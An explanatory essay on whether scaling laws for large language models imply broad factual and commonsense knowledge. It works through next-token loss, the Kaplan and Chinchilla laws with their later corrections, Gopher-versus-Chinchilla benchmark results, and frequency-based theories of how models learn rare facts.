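# Do scaling laws for large language models imply broad knowledge, including common sense?

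## What scaling laws predict, and what counts as knowledge and common sense

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Scaling laws are formulas for how its average prediction error falls as the model gets bigger, trains on more text and uses more computing power. The fall is regular enough that engineers test designs on small models and expect the results to carry over to large ones. None of the formulas has a term for knowledge, but people often take them to mean that a large enough model will know most of what people know, including things hardly anyone thinks of as knowledge, such as that a wet floor is slippery. How well the formulas support that conclusion depends on what prediction error measures and what counts as knowledge.

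### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with only four possible next words, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. Real models assign probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

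Suppose the next word in the text is *all*. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, −ln 0.44, which is 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the next word had been *that*, the loss would have been −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats. A probability of 1 for the right token would give a loss of zero. The loss does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

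A model's loss is the average of these numbers over a long text, and researchers measure it on text that the model did not see in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. The loss cannot reach zero, because a phrase like "So long and thanks for" can continue in more than one way.

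Training repeats this exercise over billions or trillions of tokens. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the true next tokens get a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer to each guess is the next token in the text.

Training a model to predict text can teach it about the world, because knowledge helps it predict the next word. Finishing the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, takes a fact, while finishing "Overnight in the freezer, the soft ice cream will" takes common sense. With invented numbers, a model that has learned only grammar and genre might give Virginia Woolf's name a probability of 0.01, as one English writer among many, for a loss of 4.6. A model that has the fact might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. In the freezer sentence, a model with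 no idea how freezers work might split its probability evenly between *melt* and *freeze*, for a loss of 0.69, while a better one might give *freeze* 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Knowledge lowers the loss in both sentences, but by much more in the one about Woolf (4.5, compared with 0.64).

A model trained to predict text also learns things that are not knowledge. Another of the textbook's examples is "The professor said that", followed by *he*, and a model trained on enough such sentences will learn to link professors with men. Training raises the probability of whatever the text contains, and Jurafsky and Martin write in their discussion of false output that the training algorithm has no way to enforce truth.

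Because loss is averaged over all tokens, rare mistakes barely affect it. If a sentence like the one about the freezer appeared once every ten thousand tokens, getting it right would lower the average loss by about 0.00006 nats. The essayist Gwern (2020) made the same point with pronouns in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Any reader would notice the mistake in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", yet a model that always matched pronoun to name would beat one that guessed at random by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). Calling a character alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds far less than that to the loss. So a tiny fall in loss may or may not reflect a large gain in common sense, and the average does not show which.

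### What grows when a model scales

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N is the number of parameters. D is the number of training tokens. Compute, or C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly 6 × N × D. For instance, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

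A power law is a relation of the form y = axᵏ. For example, the area of a square is the length of its side raised to the power of 2. In scaling laws the exponent is negative and small, so every doubling of scale removes the same small fraction of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, given enough training text. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in parameters would leave about 59% of the original loss.

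All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can be hard to get an answer from. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a sensible continuation if the text is a list of exercises, and we can't tell from it whether the model had the facts about the moon landing.

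Developers therefore add post-training. They train the base model on instructions paired with good responses, then reward it for responses that people prefer and for right answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Many current systems also reason at test time, generating intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube, explaining that sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before settling on the coffee bean.

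The distinction affects what counts as evidence. According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models, more data and more training compute. The classic scaling laws describe the loss of base models. A 2026 product that answers everyday questions well has also been improved in several other ways, so its success cannot be attributed to scale alone.

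### Facts, common sense, and using them

Factual knowledge is knowledge of particulars, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia or that Virginia Woolf was born in 1882. Such facts are largely independent of each other. A person cannot work out Australia's capital from other things they know about the country, so someone who does not know it has to look it up.

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) defines commonsense knowledge as implicit knowledge about everyday situations that people share. Its examples include physical knowledge (a car is heavier than an apple), social knowledge (a person will feel happy after receiving gifts) and temporal knowledge (cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake). Such knowledge is useful because it extends beyond stored facts to cases that nobody wrote down. Someone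 who understands why a car is heavier than an apple will also know that a van is heavier than a plum, without having seen the two compared. This makes common sense harder to test, since a right answer may come from a remembered sentence.

The border between knowledge and common sense is not sharp. An encyclopedia would list roses, dahlias and peonies as flowers, but most adults would also be surprised to have to explain that they are.

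A model can have knowledge and still use it unreliably, partly because of the way it produces text. Most systems choose each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, because always choosing the likeliest token makes the prose dull and repetitive. The earlier model that gives *freeze* a probability of 0.95 has a very low loss on that token, but with plain sampling it will still write something else one time in twenty. If a long answer depends on twenty such choices, and the errors are independent, the whole answer will be right about 36% of the time. Developers can reduce the randomness, which makes answers to the same question more consistent, but rewording the question changes the probabilities themselves. Li and colleagues found that the prompt format and scoring method, which have little to do with common sense, could shift a model's results by up to 19%. The *International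 AI Safety Report 2026* also lists inconsistent outputs to identical or similar inputs among the weaknesses of current systems.

A bad answer can also understate what a model has learned. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) pointed out that training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, and many texts contain mistakes, so the best prediction is sometimes a wrong answer. As evidence that this mattered, nost cited a comparison in the paper on GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020. Given a prompt with some solved examples, typically ten to a hundred, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either GPT-3 had learned far more than the prompts brought out, or its greater size had added little. nost argued that prompting alone could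 not settle which. Prompting can also overstate improvement, because larger models get better at working out which task the prompt sets, and an observer may mistake this for getting better at the task itself.

### From lower loss to common sense in five steps

With these terms in place, the popular reading of scaling laws comes apart into five claims:

1. Loss falls as parameters, training tokens and compute grow.
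2. A model with a lower loss has more knowledge.
3. That knowledge spans many domains.
4. It includes common sense.
5. The model uses it reliably.

Only the claim about loss is part of a scaling law. Each of the other claims needs separate evidence, and any of them could be false even if all the claims above it on the list are true.

A model's loss can fall a long way before it needs knowledge of the world. In Gwern's rough account of training, a model starts by guessing at random, with a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces the loss to around 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense only at about 2 bits. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits, and attributes the remaining gap to causality, commonsense reasoning and the understanding of other minds. If that is right, loss should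 track knowledge more closely in large modern models than in small ones, because the large models have already made the easier gains.

A lower loss does not by itself imply broader knowledge, because the loss is an average over a particular body of text. People from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of that text, and a model can improve its average by getting better at what the web already covers heavily. On common sense, Gwern listed several reasons for doubting the argument, including the possibility that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without developing anything like reasoning. He took GPT-3's performance as a sign that this had not happened. A model with a very good average can still fail the fifth claim, as the arithmetic of the freezer sentence shows.

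nost discussed a similar argument about general intelligence instead of common sense, and accepted most of it. nost agreed that loss would keep falling, that it might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities, but doubted that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. Scaling laws are of great practical interest if a noticeable gain takes ten times more compute, but not if the multiple has a hundred zeros. nost guessed that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2, a model from 2019, was not. That guess now looks wrong. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though these were reasoning systems that relied on more than pretraining. The rate of improvement still matters, because a link between loss and ability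 is of little use for prediction until someone has measured how much ability increases as loss falls.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

The gap between the first claim on the list and the rest has a name in the literature. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call it the weak scaling hypothesis that a model's error on unseen text falls as a power law of compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that cognitive ability follows, with new abilities appearing as the error drops. (Gwern uses "strong" in much the same sense but keeps "weak" for a different idea, that researchers must first invent the right algorithms one by one and can then scale each of them up.)

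The strong version is supposed to follow from the weak one by an argument about compression. A model cannot memorise text it has never seen, so to predict that text well it must hold a compact summary of the regularities behind it, and the most compact summary may be something like a simulation of the world that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find partial support for this in experiments on language models that play Othello, which contained a representation of the board that affected their choice of moves. But a board game is a small world with exact rules, and they note that little work connects such findings to how complex a model becomes in training.

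Their main complaint is about testability. The weak hypothesis is easy to test, since the loss either follows the curve or does not, but they consider it uninteresting on its own. The strong hypothesis, as its supporters usually state it, does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so no result could count against it. Part of this objection does not apply to common sense, because researchers can name the ability in advance, write the questions before they train the model, and predict a score.

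A model's score on a commonsense test may not mean what it would for a person. Psychologists trust reasoning tests in people partly because those who do well on one tend to do well on others, which suggests a common ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the IQ scores commentators have given to language models lack the correlations that make the test meaningful for people. The same may be true of commonsense tests, so a model that passes one may have learned something narrower than a person would need to pass it.

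## What the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies measured

Most of the evidence that loss falls predictably with scale comes from two studies, one by OpenAI in 2020 and one by DeepMind in 2022. Both teams found smooth curves, but they disagreed about whether a developer with a larger budget should spend it on a bigger model or on more text. That choice matters for knowledge because a model cannot learn a fact that never appears in its training text.

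### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 23 billion tokens in all, and they set some of it aside to measure the loss. Three power laws fitted the results:

- With plenty of text and training, L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.
- With a large enough model, L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.
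- With the best use of a given amount of compute, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each.

The large constants depend on how the vocabulary divides text into tokens and have no meaning of their own. By the first law, a model with a million parameters has a loss of about 4.0 nats, and one with a billion has a loss of about 2.4. Each law holds only while the other ingredients are plentiful. For example, if a developer keeps enlarging the model without adding text, the loss eventually stops falling. The model's shape made little difference. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

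The team also measured the loss on text unlike the training pages, including books and English Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on web pages as the models grew. So the improvement carried over to kinds of text that the models had not trained on. This supports the idea that scaling broadens a model's knowledge, but only mildly, because some of the improvement may have been in grammar and style.

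Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. They also recommended stopping training while the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice when they built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, and trained both on about 300 billion tokens.

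None of this work involved asking a model a question. Kaplan and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether a lower loss would improve results on language tasks. They compared the loss curve to economic growth, which is smooth in total but doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Someone who knew in 1980 exactly how fast the economy would grow could not have predicted from this that people would carry phones with maps in them. The comparison was hopeful, since a smooth curve may hide large gains in ability, but it also means that nobody can tell from the curve which gains to expect.

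The laws contradict each other at large scales. Under the 2020 advice, the amount of text grows so slowly with compute that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text. Ten thousand petaflop-days is about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times as many. Its developers avoided the contradiction by training on far more text than the 2020 advice called for.

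### The case for more text

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argued for using more text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

In one method, the Chinchilla study trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, giving smaller models more text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest did badly because they had seen too little text. Loss was lowest at a size in between, and that size grew with the budget. The best number of parameters rose as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51, where C is compute. A second method, based on whole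 training curves, gave 0.50 for both. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. The first method gave similar exponents on another collection of web text and on computer code.

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

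E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The parameter term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the data term is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The formula also gives the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so if it is fixed, a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% fewer tokens. At the optimum, the extra parameters lower the loss by as much as the missing tokens raise it, which happens when α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. Solving for N gives a model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.46.

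DeepMind ran a small direct test of the two recommendations by training two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 4.7 billion parameters, close to the size the 2020 laws recommended, and the other had 2.8 billion, close to the size DeepMind recommended. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the advice differed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 give very different model sizes when a developer extrapolates to much more compute. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first gives about 155 times as many parameters and the second about 32 times as many.

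Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the model's parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. The OpenAI team had used one schedule, suited to long runs, for all training lengths. A model partway through a long run has not yet trained at the low learning rate used at the end, so its loss is higher than it would be after a short run with a schedule matched to its length.

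Two papers from 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the OpenAI result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On web text, their starting exponent was 0.84, near the 0.88 OpenAI had found before adjusting for batch size. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which OpenAI had left out, reduced it to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, which had taken up most of the useful training of the small models, reduced it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run made little difference, bringing it to 0.57. When they instead tuned the batch size and other training settings for each model size, they got 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

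*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the discrepancy mainly to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI excluded the embedding parameters, which convert each token into numbers the model can work with. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but about half the total in a model with ten million others. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes OpenAI had studied, counted the parameters as OpenAI had, and recovered exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

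The two accounts overlap, since both involve parts of the model that matter only when the rest is small. They differ on how much the training settings mattered. Porian and colleagues found that better counting closed only part of the gap. The 2020 curves fitted well over many orders of magnitude, yet they led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing longer inferences from such curves, including the inference that models will acquire common sense.

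### Later checks on the formula

DeepMind's own formula had an error in it too. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

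Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two causes. DeepMind had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. Stopping early also explained why the published margins of error were too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

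The corrected formula supports DeepMind's main advice. It implies that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to the figure from DeepMind's other two methods, whereas the original formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper are also ambiguous, differing by up to 15.2% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. This discrepancy left the constants and the ratio of 20 almost unchanged. The trend changed only when Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the counts for small and large models by different proportions, for example by adding a fixed number of parameters to every model. Leaving out the embeddings distorts the counts in much the same way.

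The change to E is more important for the question of knowledge. The gap between a model's loss and E is the most that further learning from text could reduce the loss. For a model with Chinchilla's parameter and token counts, that gap is about 0.25 nats with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones. Correcting a curve-fitting error can therefore shrink the estimate of how much remains to be learned by about a third.

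Researchers have since questioned the formula's form as well as its constants. The formula adds a parameter term to a data term, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss as much for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that this is not quite true, and that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the formula predicts. Raising the sum of the two terms to an adjustable power cut the average error in predicting the largest models' loss from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's. At a loss near 2 nats, a 5% error is 0.1 nats, more than the whole predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

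The 2020 paper had included a formula in which the effect of adding parameters depends on the amount of text, but it did worse than DeepMind's in a later test. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to training runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict loss in runs with other ratios. The 2020 formula accounted for 50% of the variation in loss on average, and DeepMind's for 78%.

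Even when researchers agree on a formula, the data may not determine its constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Larger runs should still have lower losses, but predictions of the specific loss at a much larger amount of compute deserve much less confidence.

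### What a lower loss costs

Both sets of laws have steeply diminishing returns, although their exponents can look very different. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters. Halving it with efficiently allocated compute takes about a million times as much compute. In the Chinchilla formula, halving just the part of the loss that depends on parameters takes only about 8 times as many parameters.

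The second figure is far lower, but it refers to a much smaller quantity. The 2020 laws have no E, so the loss they predict could in principle fall to zero. In the Chinchilla formula, most of a large model's loss is E, which scale cannot remove. If DeepMind had made Chinchilla 8 times larger and trained it on the same text, the parameter term would have fallen from about 0.08 to 0.04 nats and the total loss from 1.94 to 1.90.

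To halve the part of the loss above E, a developer would need about 8 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens, or about 90 times the compute. This would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81. With the corrected constants, it would take about 50 times the compute. Llama 3.1 405B used about 60 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so developers have already scaled up by roughly enough for one such halving. A second halving would require multiplying compute by the same factor again and would lower the loss by only half as much.

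### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind tested its advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with a compute budget it treated as equal to Gopher's. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The 6 × N × D rule gives a somewhat higher figure for Chinchilla, 5.9 × 10²³ operations compared with 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher.

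With the published constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99 nats, of which the parameter term contributes 0.052 and the data term 0.251. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94, with terms of 0.084 and 0.163. Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little text. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 and 1.97, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage is about half as large.

A model could lower its average loss by 0.06 nats per token by learning one fact for every 80 or so tokens of text, if each fact reduced the loss by as much as Virginia Woolf's name in the earlier example (4.5 nats). Much of Chinchilla's gain must have come from other things, but even this small average difference could reflect a great deal of new knowledge.

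Chinchilla's measured loss was lower on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. The improvement was about 3% on abstracts of medical papers and 16% on old books. Hoffmann and colleagues then gave both models a wide range of tests. The scores in the table below are percentages of correct answers. The prompts contained no solved examples, except on MMLU, where they contained five.

| Test | What it asks for | Gopher | Chinchilla | Share of Gopher's errors removed |
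|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (unfiltered) | Answers to trivia questions, from memory | 52.8 | 67.0 | 30% |
| Natural Questions | Answers to real search queries, from memory | 10.1 | 16.6 | 7% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 | 19% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 79.3 | 83.7 | 21% |
| Winogrande | Who or what an ambiguous sentence refers to | 70.1 | 74.9 | 16% |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 79.2 | 80.8 | 8% |
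| SIQA | People's motives and reactions | 50.6 | 51.3 | 1% |
| PIQA | How to do simple physical tasks | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0% |

The largest gain was in trivia, and the two smallest were in social and physical common sense. This fits the formula, in which Chinchilla's advantage comes entirely from the data term, since more text contains more facts. It also shows that a model can have more factual knowledge than one four times its size, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to a model's knowledge.

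However, the gains did not split neatly between facts and common sense. Chinchilla gained nearly five points on Winogrande, a commonsense test. It gave almost two-thirds more right answers on Natural Questions, a test of facts, but still got most of the questions wrong. Within MMLU, its score rose from 77.7 to 90.9 in international law and from 49.4 to 67.2 in conceptual physics, but fell from 37 to 32 in college mathematics and from 35.7 to 33.3 in formal logic. The score for "global facts" rose by one point. DeepMind trained each large model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

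There was still room to improve on PIQA, which counts against the explanation that the score stayed flat because the test was nearly too easy. Models trained specifically for these tests had reached 90.1% on PIQA and 83.2% on SIQA, against Chinchilla's 81.8% and 51.3%. Those models may have learned patterns specific to the tests as well as common sense, and flaws in the questions can also limit scores.

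Size did not help much with PIQA either. GPT-3 scored 81.0%, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, scored 82.0%. Four models with 70 to 530 billion parameters thus scored within one percentage point of each other. The scores are compatible with two explanations. Ordinary text may repeat the physical knowledge in PIQA so often that all four models had already learned what they could from it, or it may rarely state the physical knowledge they still lacked.

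### What else changed between the two models

Besides changing the model's size and the amount of text, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer algorithm, AdamW instead of Adam, and stored its parameters more precisely during training. In trials on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that AdamW alone gave a lower loss. They also changed the tokenizer slightly, which they thought helped with mathematics and chemistry. All of these changes favoured Chinchilla, so the comparison overstates the benefit of a better split of the budget, by an amount that nobody measured at full scale.

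Chinchilla also had a greater chance than Gopher of having seen the test material, because it trained on more than four times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this for the tests of loss, and put more weight on MMLU, question answering and common sense, where they considered overlap less of a concern. Overlap is still possible for trivia, because trivia questions and answers circulate widely online. The old books on which Chinchilla's loss improved most are also an obvious place to look for it.

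Repetition may have helped as well. Chinchilla's training made 3.4 passes over its copy of Wikipedia, while Gopher's made only about 1.5, based on the proportions DeepMind published. A second or third pass over the same article adds no facts, but it gives the model another chance to learn those already there. The gain in trivia could therefore come from new text, repeated text or both.

GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens as Gopher and has fewer parameters. The Chinchilla formula, which is only a rough guide here because it describes models trained on DeepMind's text, predicts a loss of 2.00 nats for GPT-3, slightly worse than Gopher's 1.99. Yet GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, far above Gopher's 52.8% and close to Chinchilla's 67.0%. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, Chinchilla led GPT-3 by only about one point. Much of Chinchilla's 14-point gain over Gopher may therefore be due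 to a weakness in Gopher.

On MMLU the order was reversed, with GPT-3 scoring 43.9% and Gopher 60.0%. Differences in the training text or prompts could explain both results, but a formula whose only inputs are the numbers of parameters and tokens would not include those differences.

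## Why a lower loss means rarer facts have been learned

Pieces of knowledge differ in how often they help a model predict text. Knowing that Paris is in France helps on a huge number of web pages, while knowing who designed a village's war memorial may help on only one. If training picks up the most useful knowledge first, a model with a lower loss should know everything a weaker model knows, plus some rarer things. The rarest knowledge would then be learned last.

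### Learning in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derived a scaling law from this idea. They assumed that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. A piece can be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list. They also assumed that the model learns the most frequently useful pieces first, and that how often a piece is useful follows a power law. If the pieces are ranked from most to least frequently useful, the piece at rank k helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is positive.

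Suppose that each prediction needs one piece, and that having that piece lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount. A model with the first n pieces then has a higher loss only on tokens that need one of the others. The share of such tokens is proportional to the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k greater than n, which is close to n^−α/α. The loss above its minimum is therefore proportional to n^−α, so a power law in the usefulness of the pieces produces a power law in the loss.

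For example, suppose α is 0.34, the exponent for parameters in the original Chinchilla formula. The most useful piece then helps with about 28% of predictions, the thousandth with one in 37,000, and the millionth with one in 390 million. Rare pieces still matter in total, because a model that had learned only the thousand most useful pieces would lack the relevant piece for about 8% of predictions. With the first million, it would lack the relevant piece for about 0.8%.

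At this value of α, a model must learn about 8 times as many pieces to halve its loss above the minimum. After that, each new piece is useful so rarely that a small drop in loss takes about 15 times as many new pieces as the same drop took before the halving. If the quantization model is right, the same small drop in loss therefore reflects more learning in a strong model than in a weak one.

The same reasoning explains how the loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each piece suddenly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training small neural networks on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. As the networks were given more neurons or examples, they went quite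 abruptly from failing a given puzzle to solving it. They learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common, while the average loss followed a power law.

The pattern is less clear in real language models. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most predictions draw on several pieces at once. They also admitted that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that the idea of separate pieces was probably their riskiest assumption.

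They then looked for the pieces directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest Pythia model relied on to predict them. The group sizes fell off with rank at an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. But when they tried the method on the puzzles, where they had set the exponent at 1.4, it returned 1.1. With errors that large, we can't learn much from the method about whether 1.24 is close enough to 1.08 to support the theory.

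### What parameters and text each add

To derive an ordinary scaling law from these pieces, Michaud and colleagues had to say how many a model of a given size can learn from a given amount of text. For model size, they assumed that every piece takes up the same number of parameters. The number of pieces a model can learn then grows in proportion to its number of parameters, N, and the loss above the minimum falls as N^−α.

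For the amount of training text, they assumed that a piece has to appear a certain number of times before a model learns it. A piece that helps with one token in a million appears about a thousand times in a billion tokens. The rarest piece the model learns is one that just reaches the required number, so with ten times as much text, the model learns pieces that are ten times rarer. The number of pieces learned therefore grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss above its minimum falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

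With α at 0.34, a model with ten times the parameters has room for ten times as many pieces, and the rarest is about 22 times less common than before. Ten times the text adds less, about 5.6 times as many pieces, because most of the new text repeats things that the model has already learned. (These figures assume that the other ingredient is plentiful.)

The theory therefore makes a testable prediction that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α), which is always smaller.

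| Source of the exponents | Parameters | Data, predicted | Data, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla formula, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla formula, corrected | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Only the original Chinchilla formula comes close to the theory's prediction, and the corrected version does not. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many more studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the theory. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) put a measured statistic of large text collections into the same formulas and got exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, two to three times the values from 2020. Part of that gap may arise because the 2020 laws omit E. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*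 (2026) that leaving E out can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

Another feature of the theory has better support. In the quantization model, either the number of parameters or the amount of text can limit a model, so extra text does little for a model unless it has spare capacity. The Chinchilla formula leaves out this interaction. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on small collections of text, repeating each collection many times. Having less text raised the loss more for larger models. A formula with a gradual transition between the two limits fitted the results much better than Chinchilla's, and also better than a simpler one based on the quantization model.

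### Grammar first, then facts

The quantization model treats a grammatical rule and a date of birth as the same kind of thing. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them separately. In its account of writing, a writer picks a fact and then puts it into words using the patterns of the language. There are a limited number of patterns, and every sentence uses some of them. New facts keep appearing, and most of them are rare.

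Pan and colleagues proved limits on how quickly an ideal learner would reduce each part of the loss. The part due to grammar falls roughly as 1/D, and the part due to facts falls more slowly. If the facts follow the same power law as in the quantization model, the exponent for their part is again α/(1+α). With α at 0.34, training on ten times as much text removes about 90% of the grammar part but only 44% of the facts part. After enough training, almost everything left to learn is factual, which agrees with Gwern's rough account of training.

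Pan and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Early in training, the loss fell for all of them, because the models were learning how the descriptions were worded. After that, it fell first for the people who appeared most often.

A model's size also set a frequency below which it did not learn the facts, even after thorough training. The smallest models were right about people mentioned often in the training data and wrong about those mentioned rarely, while larger models were also right about some of the rarer people. So when a model gives a false answer, the right one may still have appeared many times in its training data.

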